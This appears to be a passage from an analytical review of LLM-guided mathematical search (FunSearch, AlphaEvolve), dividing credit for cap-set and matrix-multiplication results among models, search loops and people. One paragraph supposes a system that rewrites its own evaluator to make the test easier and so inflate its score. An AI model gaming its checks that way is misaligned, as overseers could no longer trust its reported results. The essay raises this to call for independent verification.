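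Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because mathematicians had already solved this problem. They fixed the score by replacing the straight lines with ones that provably never run below the true curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct answer. On an open problem, the same mistake could have looked like a new record, much like the inflated scheduling scores in the study by Oved and colleagues.

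### Edits by an expert and by a model

Kravatskiy and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a model could do the work that people contribute. They first reformulated the task themselves, so that their model writes three functions instead of a complete search program. These functions create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb one by a chosen amount. Fixed code alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a result only if it is no worse than the current arrangement, a method known as basin-hopping.

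They compared this with evolving complete programs, with three runs of each under the same evolutionary settings and time limits. The first problem was to pack 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, whose average side length fell from 3.9309 to 3.9261. On another autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, the average rose from 0.9430 to 0.9494. The reported *p*-values of 0.009 and 0.049 match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would give about 0.02 and 0.1, so the evidence is reasonable for the hexagons and weak for the inequality.

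An expert then edited the evolved hexagon program by replacing its numerical optimizer, softening the initial penalties and loosening the limits on its variables and iterations. The side length fell from 4.6188 to 4.6136 for 17 hexagons and from 5.4848 to 5.4000 for 23. Both were new records, and the paper also claims one for 14 hexagons. The side length did not change for 11 hexagons, the case used to evolve the program.

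Gemini 3 Pro also edited the same program, and the result for 11 hexagons got worse, from 3.9245 to 3.9270, although the edited version had more search rounds. Like the expert, the model softened the penalties. Kravatskiy and colleagues attribute the worse result to another of its changes, a new orientation for the starting grid that reduced the variety of starting arrangements. When Gemini 3 Pro edited one of the complete programs, the hexagons overlapped.

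The comparison is uneven because the prompt allowed the model to change only constants, parameter values and arguments, whereas the expert could replace the optimizer. The expert's gains also came at sizes for which the paper reports no comparable test of the model's edits. The result was milder in a broader test on 90 arrangements of points on high-dimensional spheres, where the unedited program improved on the best known arrangements by 0.075 percent on average and a version edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on them by 0.062 percent. Kravatskiy and colleagues expect better results from agents that test their edits under different settings, which seems likely given how much private experiments helped Peng and colleagues' agents.

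The expert's work on the autocorrelation inequality was closer to a new formulation. AlphaEvolve's best answer was a step function with 50,000 steps, which scored 0.96102. The expert modified the evolved program to start from that function and refine it to 1.6 million steps, which raised the score to 0.96258. Adding steps enlarges *X* much as adding Hermite coefficients does. Most of the final score came from AlphaEvolve's solution, and the expert's changes and the extra searching together added 0.00156.

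### Whether the human share cancels out

One could argue that what people supply doesn't help to divide the credit between the model and the loop, because people also choose the variables, constraints and score for a conventional computer search. If their share is about the same in every search, it should cancel out of any comparison.

When two methods use the same formulation, prompt and evaluator, the people who prepared them can't be the reason that one method scores higher. But the formulation still affects how large the difference can be. A study limited to the two-number version of the uncertainty inequality would find no effect from the model or the loop, while a study of the kissing problem could find a huge one. In comparisons between published systems, such as ShinkaEvolve's with its rivals, human help can also explain part of the difference, because the prompts and starting programs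 contained different amounts of it.

People seem to do a smaller share of the work in LLM-guided searches than in conventional ones. Georgiev and colleagues say preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, and they expect an equivalent traditional setup would typically take significantly longer. For problems such as the uncertainty inequality, they prepared the evaluator and the prompt and left the optimization method to AlphaEvolve. People do less of the work of writing that method because the model and the loop took it over together, so the time saved doesn't show which of the two contributed more.

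The estimate of a few hours comes from people who say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice. It also leaves out the years that other mathematicians spent developing the Laguerre formulation or the Singer sets. The experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* needed many months. The human share probably varies more between problems than between search methods.

It would shrink further if systems could revise their own formulations. Gideoni and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a program could in theory invent a new formulation and verify it, but that this "has not been observed in practice". AlphaEvolve has at least exposed an error in a human analysis. Georgiev and colleagues believed they had a complete description of the constants for which an inequality about polynomials holds, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The search couldn't rule out some constants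 they had excluded. When they inspected its polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They then wrote down the corrected inequalities themselves, and another mathematician later proved them.

A system allowed to rewrite its evaluator could also raise its score by making the test easier. A person or another program would have to verify that the new evaluator still tests solutions to the original problem. In the triangle problem, the researchers did this with an inequality. As edge density rises, the minimum triangle density can't fall, and it rises at most three times as fast.

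## The cap-set results with each part of FunSearch removed

Halfway through FunSearch's work on improving the bound on how fast cap sets grow, people changed the formulation after reading a program the search had written. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the parts of FunSearch on the new formulation, so their tests show what the model and the loop add after people have made the problem much smaller.

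### Cap sets and their growth rate

With FunSearch's starting function, the skeleton goes through the nine two-dimensional vectors in dictionary order. It adds (0,0) and (0,1), which rules out (0,2) because the three sum to zero modulo 3 in both positions. It then adds (1,0) and (1,1). Each remaining vector would sum to zero with two of these four, so the skeleton stops at four vectors, the largest possible size in two dimensions. In three dimensions the same function gives 8 vectors, while the largest cap set has 9, so a better function has to rank the vectors differently.

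Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. They also want to know how fast the largest size *c*ₙ grows with the dimension *n*, which they measure by the capacity

$$C=\sup_n c_n^{1/n}.$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity *C*, because concatenating every vector of one cap set with every vector of another produces a cap set in more dimensions. The 112-vector cap set in six dimensions gives a lower bound of 112^{1/6}, or about 2.1955, while FunSearch's 512-vector cap set in eight dimensions gives only 2.1810. The 512-vector set is a record in its own dimension but doesn't improve the bound on the capacity, so FunSearch's two cap-set results need separate explanations.

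The better bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set also consists of vectors with digits 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has exactly *w* nonzero digits among its *n* positions, and no two vectors have all their nonzero digits in the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their digits are 012, 001 or 002, in some order. The vectors (0,1,2), (1,2,0) and (2,0,1) form an admissible set. The vectors (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) don't, because their digits in every position are 011 in some order.

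An admissible set can have at most one vector for each choice of *w* places out of *n*. Mathematicians call a set that reaches this limit full and write it *I*(*n*,*w*). *I*(15,10), for example, has 3,003 vectors. To build a cap set, one replaces the digits with vectors from six-dimensional sets of 12 and 112 elements. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, a paper on a later LLM-guided system, give the size of the result, from which an admissible set with *s* vectors implies

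$$C\ge\left(s\,b_0^{\,n-w}\,b_1^{\,w}\right)^{1/(6mn)},\qquad b_0=12\,m\cdot 112^{m-1},\quad b_1=112^m.$$

Here *m* is a whole number used in an intermediate step of the construction. For *I*(15,10) with *m* = 5, the cap set is in 450 dimensions and the bound is 2.219486.

### The symmetry that people found in a program

Tyrrell (2022) set the record before FunSearch in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*. He used a SAT solver, a standard program that looks for yes-or-no values satisfying a list of logical conditions.

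| Bound on *C* | Vectors in the admissible set | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2180 | 330, full *I*(11,7) | SAT solver with handmade constraints |
| 2.2184 | 792, full *I*(12,7) | FunSearch |
| 2.2195 | 3,003, full *I*(15,10) | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2200 | 43,596 of a possible 54,264, with *n* = 21 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |
| 2.2202 | 237,984 of a possible 346,104, with *n* = 24 | FunSearch, symmetric sets only |

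After FunSearch had found a full *I*(12,7), Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the priority function to learn how it worked. They also ran FunSearch again from that function, using a score that still rewarded large sets but deducted a tiny amount for every rejected vector with a higher priority than some vector in the set. A function with few such rejects describes the set more directly. The second search produced a longer function whose pattern was easier to see.

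That function used only the remainder of each position's number after division by 4. The twelve positions therefore fell into four groups of three, and every condition in the code compared entries within one group. Rotating the three entries of a group left a vector's priority unchanged. The researchers checked that the finished set had the same symmetry and guessed that large symmetric sets exist in other dimensions too. They then rewrote the skeleton so that it could build only symmetric sets.

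This made the problem far smaller. A full *I*(15,10) has 3,003 vectors with ten nonzero digits each, so building one means choosing between 1 and 2 in 30,030 places. In a symmetric set, each vector determines all its rotations, so only 101 vectors need choosing. Each group of three digits that contains a nonzero digit has two permitted versions, which leaves 455 choices between two options.

FunSearch raised the bound by 0.0004 before people imposed the symmetry and by another 0.0018 afterwards. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the symmetry. Zhai and colleagues write that FunSearch discovered it. In a critical review of the FunSearch paper, the computer scientist Ernest Davis gives "99.99% of the credit" to Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, who Davis says spotted it. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025), a philosophical paper on the cap-set work,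 credits the arrangement of the components and describes them as reaching better solutions "without human intervention into the domain-specific logic of the problem". That description roughly fits the 512-element set, once people had written the skeleton, but not the capacity bounds above 2.2184, because people changed the domain-specific logic to get them.

Davis's percentage goes too far the other way. Three of five FunSearch runs found a full *I*(12,7), and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1 percent of all full *I*(12,7) sets are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues attribute this to the search's preference for short programs and the model's tendency to write code as people do. Code that treats many positions alike is short and ordinary, and it tends to produce symmetric sets. They didn't test whether short programs from another source would show the same preference. Still,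 the model and the search loop produced a rare kind of object without being told to look for symmetry. People had to recognize what was special about it and guess that the same property would help elsewhere.

### Five versions of the system

For the ablations, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for a full symmetric *I*(15,10). Each version of FunSearch had five runs of about 2.5 million programs.

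| Version | What changed | Full sets in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | Nothing | 2 |
| One program per prompt | The model saw one earlier program instead of two | 1 |
| Single island | All programs shared one population | 0 |
| No evolution | Every prompt was the starting prompt | 0 |
| No skeleton | The model wrote code that lists the vectors in order | 0 |

With so few runs, the counts of successful runs prove little on their own. A version with a true success rate of 40 percent would fail five times in a row about 8 percent of the time. The average set size is better evidence, and the complete system had the best average. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that removing evolution or the skeleton hurt results most. They published the averages only as curves, on a graph whose scale runs from about 400 missing vectors to about 50.

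If the curves end within that scale, every weakened version still beat the earlier record on average. By the formula above, a set missing 400 vectors gives a bound of 2.2188, and about 2,220 of the 3,003 vectors are enough to match Tyrrell's 2.2180. So once people had imposed the symmetry, setting a new record was much easier than completing the set, and the versions differ clearly only on the second task.

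The version without evolution is large-scale repeated sampling. Its failure is good evidence that the loop matters, because the model, the skeleton and the number of programs stayed the same. But the fixed prompt contained only a function that returns 0 for every vector, plus a line or two of description. In FunSearch the model learns what a good function looks like almost entirely from the earlier programs in its prompt, so removing evolution also removed most of its information about the problem. Gideoni and colleagues' repeated sampling, which did so well on other problems, worked from a specification of the problem. In a fairer test of selection, Codey's prompt would have included randomly chosen programs that ran, or at least an explanation of admissible sets.

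The version without a skeleton kept more of the fixed code than its name suggests. The model had to write code that outputs all the candidate vectors in order, instead of a function that scores one vector. Fixed code still went through the list greedily, skipped every vector that broke a rule and built a symmetric set, so the result was always valid. The ablation measures the benefit of asking the model for a small function, but it gives little evidence of how FunSearch would do if people supplied only the problem and the evaluator.

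The evidence for islands and for two-program prompts is weaker. Without separate islands, the search found large sets but never a full one. With one program per prompt, it succeeded once instead of twice, which could easily be luck. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that this version was also worse at finding the largest cap sets in eight dimensions.

### Another model, and no model at all

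With StarCoder in place of Codey, FunSearch failed to complete *I*(15,10) in all five runs, but it still found sets large enough to beat the old capacity bound. To test whether the loop needs a language model at all, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced Codey with random edits and left the islands, skeleton and evaluator unchanged. Their mutation program inserts a new variable at a random place in the function and sets it to the result of a random operation, such as a sum, a remainder or a logarithm. It also deletes each existing operation with probability 0.1 and alters others. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 vectors of a full set, and the runs had stopped improving. The results were still better than the researchers expected, which they took as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolutionary loop contribute.

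A set with 240 vectors missing is 92 percent complete, but that does not mean random edits can do 92 percent of the model's work. *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (Davis, 2024), the review mentioned above, gives figures from FunSearch's best run that help put the percentage in context.

| Search for *I*(15,10) | Vectors found | Bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting function | 1,842 | 2.2171 |
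| FunSearch, best run, 840 model calls | 2,535 | 2.2187 |
| Random edits, over 50 million programs | At most 2,763 | At most 2.2191 |
| FunSearch, best run, 88,548 calls | 2,928 | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch, best run, 1,732,100 calls | 3,003 | 2.2195 |

The starting function, which ranks no vector above another, already fills 61 percent of the set. Random edits closed at most 79 percent of the remaining gap. The last vectors are much the hardest to add, so a search that stalls with 240 missing has not reached the difficult part. FunSearch's best run closed 60 percent of the gap in its first 840 calls but used 95 percent of its calls on the final 75 vectors.

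The two proposers differ more clearly in speed than in final percentage. Within 88,548 calls, FunSearch's best run passed the highest result that random edits reached with more than 500 times as many programs. Random edits cost far less to generate than model output, so the difference in cost is smaller than the difference in program count, but every program still has to be evaluated. Davis, who is skeptical of FunSearch in most respects, calls the speed of its early progress astonishing.

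Romera-Paredes and colleagues used known answers to improve the random edits, tuning the mutation program until it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best functions and repeatedly adding missing operations by hand. Even so, their list of operations contains no loops, comparisons or if-statements, while the FunSearch function that completed *I*(15,10) consists mostly of comparisons between nearby digits inside loops. This limited set of operations may partly explain the plateau. A richer set might have let the random edits get further, or it might have made good programs harder to find by producing more useless ones.

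Random edits also started from the symmetric skeleton, which people had designed after reading a program written by a language model. Nobody has reported whether random edits could have found a full *I*(12,7) without the symmetry, or whether anyone could have seen the symmetry in the resulting code. With the skeleton, a set missing 240 vectors would comfortably beat Tyrrell's record, so random edits may well have set a record too, although Romera-Paredes and colleagues don't claim this.

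The earlier question was whether FunSearch's loop needs something code models share or only varied code that runs. On the cap-set problem, varied code was enough to find a large set, but only a model trained on human code completed it.

Zhai and colleagues add some evidence on model size from a different problem, the Shannon capacity of graphs, which also combines a priority function with a greedy skeleton. Their system asks the model to mark adjustable parts of its code, then searches over the settings automatically. To match the best known result, Qwen2.5 Coder, with 7 billion parameters, needed an average of 796 calls over three runs, and Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion, needed 1,488. Runs of the same model sometimes differed by a factor of five or more, so little can be concluded from their order. One 8-billion-parameter model failed in all three runs, apparently because it often ignored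 the instructions. Size mattered little above a basic level of competence, but the automatic search over settings contributed to the results and may have hidden differences between the models.

### How often FunSearch finds the 512-element set

Romera-Paredes and colleagues report success rates for 15 admissible-set runs, all of which beat the old capacity bound. Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512-element cap set. At that rate, it takes about 100 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. With only four successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 to 7 percent.

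No published experiment shows which part of FunSearch was responsible for those four successes. Apart from the remark about one-program prompts, the ablations cover only *I*(15,10). The 512-element set came from a search over full vectors in eight dimensions, without the symmetry, so we can't assume the results for random edits apply to it.

The program behind the set gives some idea of what the search found. A vector's priority depends heavily on whether it has the same digit in mirrored positions, counted from the front and from the back. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to work out a direct description of the set by hand. It consists of four blocks of 128 vectors. One block contains every vector that has no 0s and matches in at least two of three mirrored pairs, which is exactly half of all vectors without a 0. Although the search started from a constant function, the resulting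 construction closely resembles the Hill cap, a 112-element set in six dimensions that mathematicians have known since the 1970s.

Zhai and colleagues' system found a 512-element set in three of five runs, a far higher rate than 4 in 140. However, their prompt included a hint that the score depends on relationships between each digit, its mirror image and its neighbors. People had extracted the mirrored positions from FunSearch's program two years earlier. The hint, the newer models and the automatic search over settings could each explain the improvement, and Zhai and colleagues report that hints of this kind helped a great deal.

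### Against a SAT solver

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, the kind of tool used to set the previous record. They ran the solver on the plain problem and again with Tyrrell's handmade constraints, which he had found partly by what he called educated guesswork.

| Method | *I*(9,5) | *I*(10,6) | *I*(11,7) | *I*(12,7) | *I*(15,10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solver, plain problem | Yes | No | No | No | No |
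| FunSearch, plain problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SAT solver, handmade constraints | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FunSearch, symmetric sets only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The solver had plenty of computing time. For each problem, the researchers ran 1,024 copies of it for at least 50 hours each, over 51,000 hours in total. By comparison, a FunSearch experiment with two million samples uses about 160 evaluators for two days, or about 7,700 hours, plus 15 graphics processors to run the language model.

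The comparison on the plain problem is fair and clearly favors FunSearch, which found *I*(12,7) when the SAT solver missed it even with an expert's constraints. The comparison on *I*(15,10) isn't fair, because the solver was never given the symmetry. It had 30,030 choices to make, so its failure isn't surprising. The symmetry would reduce these to 455, which is small by the standards of modern SAT solvers, though size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Until someone runs the solver with the symmetry, *I*(15,10) can't count as evidence that a language model was needed after the symmetry was known.

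Before FunSearch, the team had tried reinforcement learning that built the mathematical objects directly. Alhussein Fawzi, one of the paper's senior researchers, told Davis that this did not scale to large problems and that they had not tried reinforcement learning on functions. In the slides, Omar Fawzi attributes FunSearch's success partly to the problem's structure, since a highly structured problem may have a solution that a short program can describe. On that view, some of the credit belongs to the people who chose to search for programs.

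### Davis's objection

Davis sees FunSearch as a genetic algorithm that happens to use a language model for its mutations. He says the model never learns what problem it is working on. He argues that if an AI with superhuman mathematical ability replaced the model, it would have no opportunity to use that ability. He concludes that we can learn nothing about a language model's knowledge of mathematics from FunSearch's success.

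Davis is wrong about the prompt, which keeps the function's description, stating that the function returns the priority for adding a vector to the cap set. A superhuman mathematician could infer a good deal from that. We don't know whether Codey did, because no ablation removed the description. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model uses little context about the problem, so they are closer to Davis on the main point than his tone suggests.

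Davis's comparison to a mutation operator is apt, but mutation operators vary widely in quality. Random edits did far worse in the same loop, even though people put considerable effort into making them work at all. The model contributed knowledge of how people write useful functions, not of cap sets. Davis is right that the results aren't evidence of mathematical reasoning.

He also wondered whether a cleverer skeleton might get better results with a simpler priority function. The researchers had tried one variation, letting the function depend on the vectors already in the set, and got no improvement. They didn't report trying the other search methods he lists, such as swapping vectors in and out of a finished set.

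Davis expected FunSearch to be among the least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics. The many results from AlphaEvolve and its relatives count against that forecast, but these systems also gave the model the information he complained FunSearch's model lacked. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger models, while FunSearch did not. This fits Davis's view that FunSearch left most of a good model's ability unused.

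### Bounds since FunSearch

In 2022 Tyrrell calculated that even the best imaginable admissible sets, used with the same six-dimensional building blocks, would give a bound of at most 124^{1/6}, about 2.233. He did not expect computer searches for more admissible sets to raise the bound significantly. FunSearch closed about 15 percent of the gap between his record and that limit. Zhai and colleagues then reached 2.2203 with a symmetric set in 27 dimensions, three more than FunSearch had used, which improved the bound by only 0.0001.

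Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, claims a bound of 2.2292 from a different construction, and mentions an intermediate result of 2.22175 that Eric Naslund had announced. Earlier constructions required the small building blocks to be cap sets themselves. Lu allows blocks that contain lines, and labels positions with two colors so that the complete set contains no lines. The proof relies on a finite computer check and has not been peer reviewed. If it holds, the new construction raised the bound by about four times as much as FunSearch did with the symmetry step included.

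Nobody seems to have published a 512-element cap set in eight dimensions found without a language model. This is only weak evidence that a language model is necessary, because few people may have tried since FunSearch made the set public, and they would gain little from finding it again.

### Dividing the credit for the cap-set results

For the capacity bound, the reformulation made the biggest difference. With the symmetric skeleton, even a function that ranks nothing gives a bound of 2.2171. The loop with random edits can raise this by up to 0.0020, and the language model adds at least another 0.0004 by completing the set. The rest of the gain to 2.2202 comes from the larger sets in 21 and 24 dimensions, for which there are no ablations.

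Adding the parts in this order understates the model's contribution, because the symmetry came from a program the model had helped to write. Without FunSearch's *I*(12,7), people might have found the symmetry later or not at all. The bound is most fairly described as a joint discovery: the model and the loop produced an unusual example, a person understood it, and the search then used that person's insight. In the last stage, the loop mattered more than which of the two code models was used, and having a code model mattered more for speed and for the final vectors than for beating the old record.

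People contributed less to the 512-element set. They wrote a plain greedy skeleton that builds a set of 256 vectors on its own, and the model and the loop found the function that doubled this number. It is still unclear how much of that improvement came from the model and how much from the loop. Only 4 of 140 runs succeeded, so an ablation large enough to settle the question would take a lot of compute.

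## The matrix-multiplication results and the optimizer inside them

FunSearch's evolved functions only rank vectors, but the programs AlphaEvolve evolved for matrix multiplication run their own searches. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "developed a search algorithm that found" the procedure with 48 multiplications. That algorithm is a numerical optimizer, so anyone dividing the credit has to consider the optimizer and its computing time as well as the model and the loop.

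### Multiplications as terms in a sum

The ordinary way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices *A* and *B* takes eight multiplications, two for each of the four entries of the product *C*. The top right entry, for example, is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂. Strassen's method needs only seven. Two of his seven products are

$$m_3=a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}),\qquad m_5=(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22},$$

and adding them gives the top right entry, because the two copies of *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ cancel. Each of these products also helps to form a second entry of *C*, and sharing of this kind saves a multiplication.

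Strassen's method still works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the method on the blocks, and again for each product of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 the ordinary way. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, a scheme that multiplies *k* × *k* matrices with *R* multiplications needs roughly *n* to the power log*ₖ R* multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices. The exponent is about 2.807 for Strassen's scheme and 2.792 for a 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications.

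Perminov (2026), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats*, sets out the usual way to turn this into a search problem. Each multiplication in a scheme takes a weighted sum of the entries of *A*, multiplies it by a weighted sum of the entries of *B*, and adds the result to the entries of *C*, again with weights. Call the three lists of weights *u*, *v* and *w*. Now let *T* be a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one axis for each matrix. It contains a 1 wherever the ordinary method adds the product of a particular entry of *A* and a particular entry of *B* to a particular entry of *C*, and 0 everywhere else. The scheme is correct exactly when

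$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_r\otimes v_r\otimes w_r,$$

where each term on the right is the table formed by multiplying every number in *u* by every number in *v* and every number in *w*.

The number of terms is the number of multiplications, so finding a faster method means writing the same table as a sum of fewer terms. The smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. The table for 2 × 2 matrices has 64 cells, eight of which contain a 1. The table for 4 × 4 matrices has 4,096 cells, and a scheme with 48 terms has 2,304 weights to choose. Nobody knows the rank even for 3 × 3 matrices, for which the best known scheme, dating from 1976, uses 23 multiplications.

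### What the language model edited

AlphaEvolve's starting program was a standard gradient-based optimizer. It drew random weights and used Adam, a common optimization method, to adjust them to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The changes that Novikov and colleagues print show that this program already used complex numbers. It varied only two settings, the size of the initial weights and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

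Alexey Smirnov had already used the same basic approach, numerical optimization, to find matrix-multiplication schemes by 2013. Novikov and colleagues cite his work for the earlier bounds on 40 of the 54 formats in their table. People therefore supplied the tensor formulation, a working optimizer of a known type, and the choice of complex numbers.

The evaluator ran each candidate program from many random starts on a set of matrix sizes. It rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer so that any successful scheme would be exact. The prompt asked the model to encourage solutions close to such values. The score included both the lowest rank the program reached for each size and the fraction of starts that reached it. The fraction lets the loop select among programs even when none sets a record, because a program that reaches the old record more often scores higher.

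The program that found the 48-multiplication scheme was the product of 15 successive changes. They added about 150 lines, roughly half of them in the loss function, the formula that the optimizer tries to minimize. The new code

- penalizes large weights and weights far from integers or half-integers, with a strength that varies during the run;
- adds random noise to the weights, to the gradients and to the table *T* itself;
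- starts from smaller weights and periodically tightens a soft limit on their size;
- raises the number of settings from two to 13 and samples each of them from a range.

Most of these techniques are familiar from training neural networks. That fits the view in *The boring truth about AlphaEvolve*, a blog post by an academic who works on evolutionary algorithms. He credits the model with bringing in existing knowledge of a problem, and the evolutionary part with going beyond it.

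It is unclear how many of the 15 changes mattered, because Novikov and colleagues don't report testing the finished program with individual changes removed. One piece of the code, labeled "hallucination loss", replaces randomly chosen weights with noise. According to its comment, this encourages exploration. But the program computes the table from the weights before replacing them, so the noise affects only the penalties, not the main error. The replacement may still have helped by switching off the penalties on those weights, or it may have been kept only because it was in the same program as a useful change.

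Most of the results, including the 4 × 4 scheme, came from the simple starting program. For some other sizes, the team improved the results further by adding its own ideas to the starting program, such as randomness in the evaluation function or evolutionary methods. The team doesn't say which sizes these were.

Of the 54 formats, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short on two. To multiply a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 9 matrix, it needed 108 multiplications, while Smirnov's scheme needs 104. The title of Smirnov's paper suggests that his scheme may be impossible to write without irrational numbers. If so, the evaluator's rounding rule excluded it, and AlphaEvolve could not have found it even with a better model, loop or optimizer. AlphaEvolve also fell short for 6 × 6 matrices, where it needed 156 multiplications and the best known result is 153.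 Programs for such large sizes often ran out of memory when Novikov and colleagues tried them on a single accelerator.

### The ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested five weakened versions of AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem and two of them on the kissing problem.

| Version | What changed | Matrices | Kissing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every prompt contained the starting program | Yes | Yes |
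| No context | The prompt gave no extra information about the problem | Yes | Yes |
| No prompt evolution | The model could not add to its own instructions | Yes | No |
| No full-file evolution | Only the loss function could change | Yes | No |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture | Yes | No |

Novikov and colleagues conclude that every component brought a significant improvement. They ran each version three times and report the results only as curves of a combined score, averaged over all the matrix formats or dimensions tested. The scale covers about ten points for matrices and 50 for kissing numbers, but they don't explain how a point converts to multiplications saved or spheres added. The direction of the results is therefore better established than their size. Even if all three runs of the complete system beat all three of a weakened version, that would happen by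 chance one time in 20 if the two were equally good. Averaging over many targets makes each run more informative than a score on one target, but it hides whether any weakened version found the 48-multiplication scheme.

The version without evolution is a form of repeated sampling. Its curve, like the others, is plotted against the fraction of a compute budget used, so the comparison was probably at equal compute, though the size of the budget is not public. But every sample was a single response to the same simple optimizer, while the record program was built up through 15 changes. The result shows that accumulating edits beats sampling single edits to the starting program, but not how the model would do if asked to write the best complete decomposition program it could, which is closer to the repeated sampling that did well in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments. Like most experiments on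 search loops, the ablation also lacks a version that builds on randomly chosen earlier programs.

The small-model ablation supports the claim that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, benefits from stronger models. But it also replaced a mixture of models with a single one, so some of the drop in performance may come from less variety. The full-file ablation suggests that some useful changes were outside the loss function, which is plausible given how the new code was distributed.

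The most informative missing test would use the whole computing budget to run the starting optimizer without a language model, trying more random starts and tuning its two settings. AlphaEvolve evaluated thousands of programs, each from many starts, and some of its success may come simply from running gradient descent on this problem so many times. Nobody has reported how often the starting optimizer reaches 48, or 49, with that much computing time.

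### AlphaTensor and flip graphs

Other searches without a language model give an indirect comparison. AlphaTensor, which Google DeepMind published in 2022, treats the decomposition as a single-player game and uses reinforcement learning to play it. It found a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Two of the records for ordinary numbers in AlphaEvolve's table still come from AlphaTensor, and AlphaEvolve only matched them.

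Flip graphs are simpler, as Kauers and Wood (2025) explain in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*. The search begins with a correct scheme and changes it at random in ways that keep it correct. If two terms share a list of weights, for instance, the search can replace them using the identity

$$a\otimes b\otimes c+a\otimes b'\otimes c'=a\otimes(b+b')\otimes c+a\otimes b'\otimes(c'-c).$$

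This "flip" leaves the number of terms unchanged. After many flips, two terms may share two lists, and the search can then merge them into one, which saves a multiplication. Occasionally the search does the reverse and adds a term to get out of a dead end. The method has no learned component and no numerical optimizer, but it takes many steps. For a 3 × 4 by 4 × 6 product, one of Kauers and Wood's procedures allows up to 7,200 walks of 7.2 million steps each to save another multiplication before it stops.

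The starting point also matters a great deal here. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, who introduced flip graphs, could not get below 97 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices when they started from the ordinary method, but they easily reached 95 when they started from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication scheme. A year later, Arai and colleagues reached 94 without AlphaTensor by building up from smaller matrices. (All these figures are for arithmetic modulo 2.) Their improvements also greatly reduced the computation the search needed. According to *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025), they could reproduce the original flip-graph results on a laptop in under an hour. Moosbauer and Michael Poole then reached 93, which AlphaEvolve later matched, by restricting the search to symmetric schemes. As *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*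 (2026) explains, this restriction makes the graph smaller but prevents the search from finding any other scheme. People had made the same tradeoff when they built symmetry into FunSearch's skeleton.

Kauers and Wood let the search move between matrix sizes by joining and cutting schemes. The last column of the table below gives the best results from flip-graph searches that did not start from AlphaEvolve's schemes. A format such as 3 × 4 × 6 means a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 6 matrix.

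| Format | Previous record in AlphaEvolve's table | AlphaEvolve | Flip graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 × 6 | 56 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 × 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 | 64 |
| 3 × 4 × 8 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| 3 × 5 × 7 | 82 | 80 | 79 |
| 4 × 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 | 90 (89 modulo 2) |

Flip graphs have produced schemes with fewer multiplications than AlphaEvolve's for two of its 14 improved formats, and with the same number for two more. For one of those two ties, they also produced a scheme with fewer multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2. Their best scheme for 3 × 4 × 7 uses one more multiplication than AlphaEvolve's. Kauers and Wood list no improvements for the other nine formats, including 4 × 4. The flip-graph result for 4 × 5 × 6, with 90 multiplications, appeared at about the same time as AlphaEvolve's, and the other flip-graph results came some months later.

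The 3 × 4 × 6 case shows that the starting scheme with the fewest multiplications may not lead to the best result. Joining a 3 × 4 × 5 scheme to a 3 × 4 × 1 scheme gave 58 multiplications, which the search reduced to 56. Joining two 3 × 2 × 6 schemes gave 60, but the search reduced that to 54.

Some of the flip-graph schemes initially had awkward weights. The one with 73 multiplications included fractions whose denominators involved twelve different primes. Perminov later found schemes with whole-number weights for 3 × 4 × 8 with 73 multiplications and 3 × 5 × 7 with 79, and one for 3 × 4 × 6 with 54 that uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. His searches ran on a laptop, a 20-core workstation and, for a few schemes, a 96-core cluster. They improved the best known results for 79 formats, most of them larger than those AlphaEvolve had tried.

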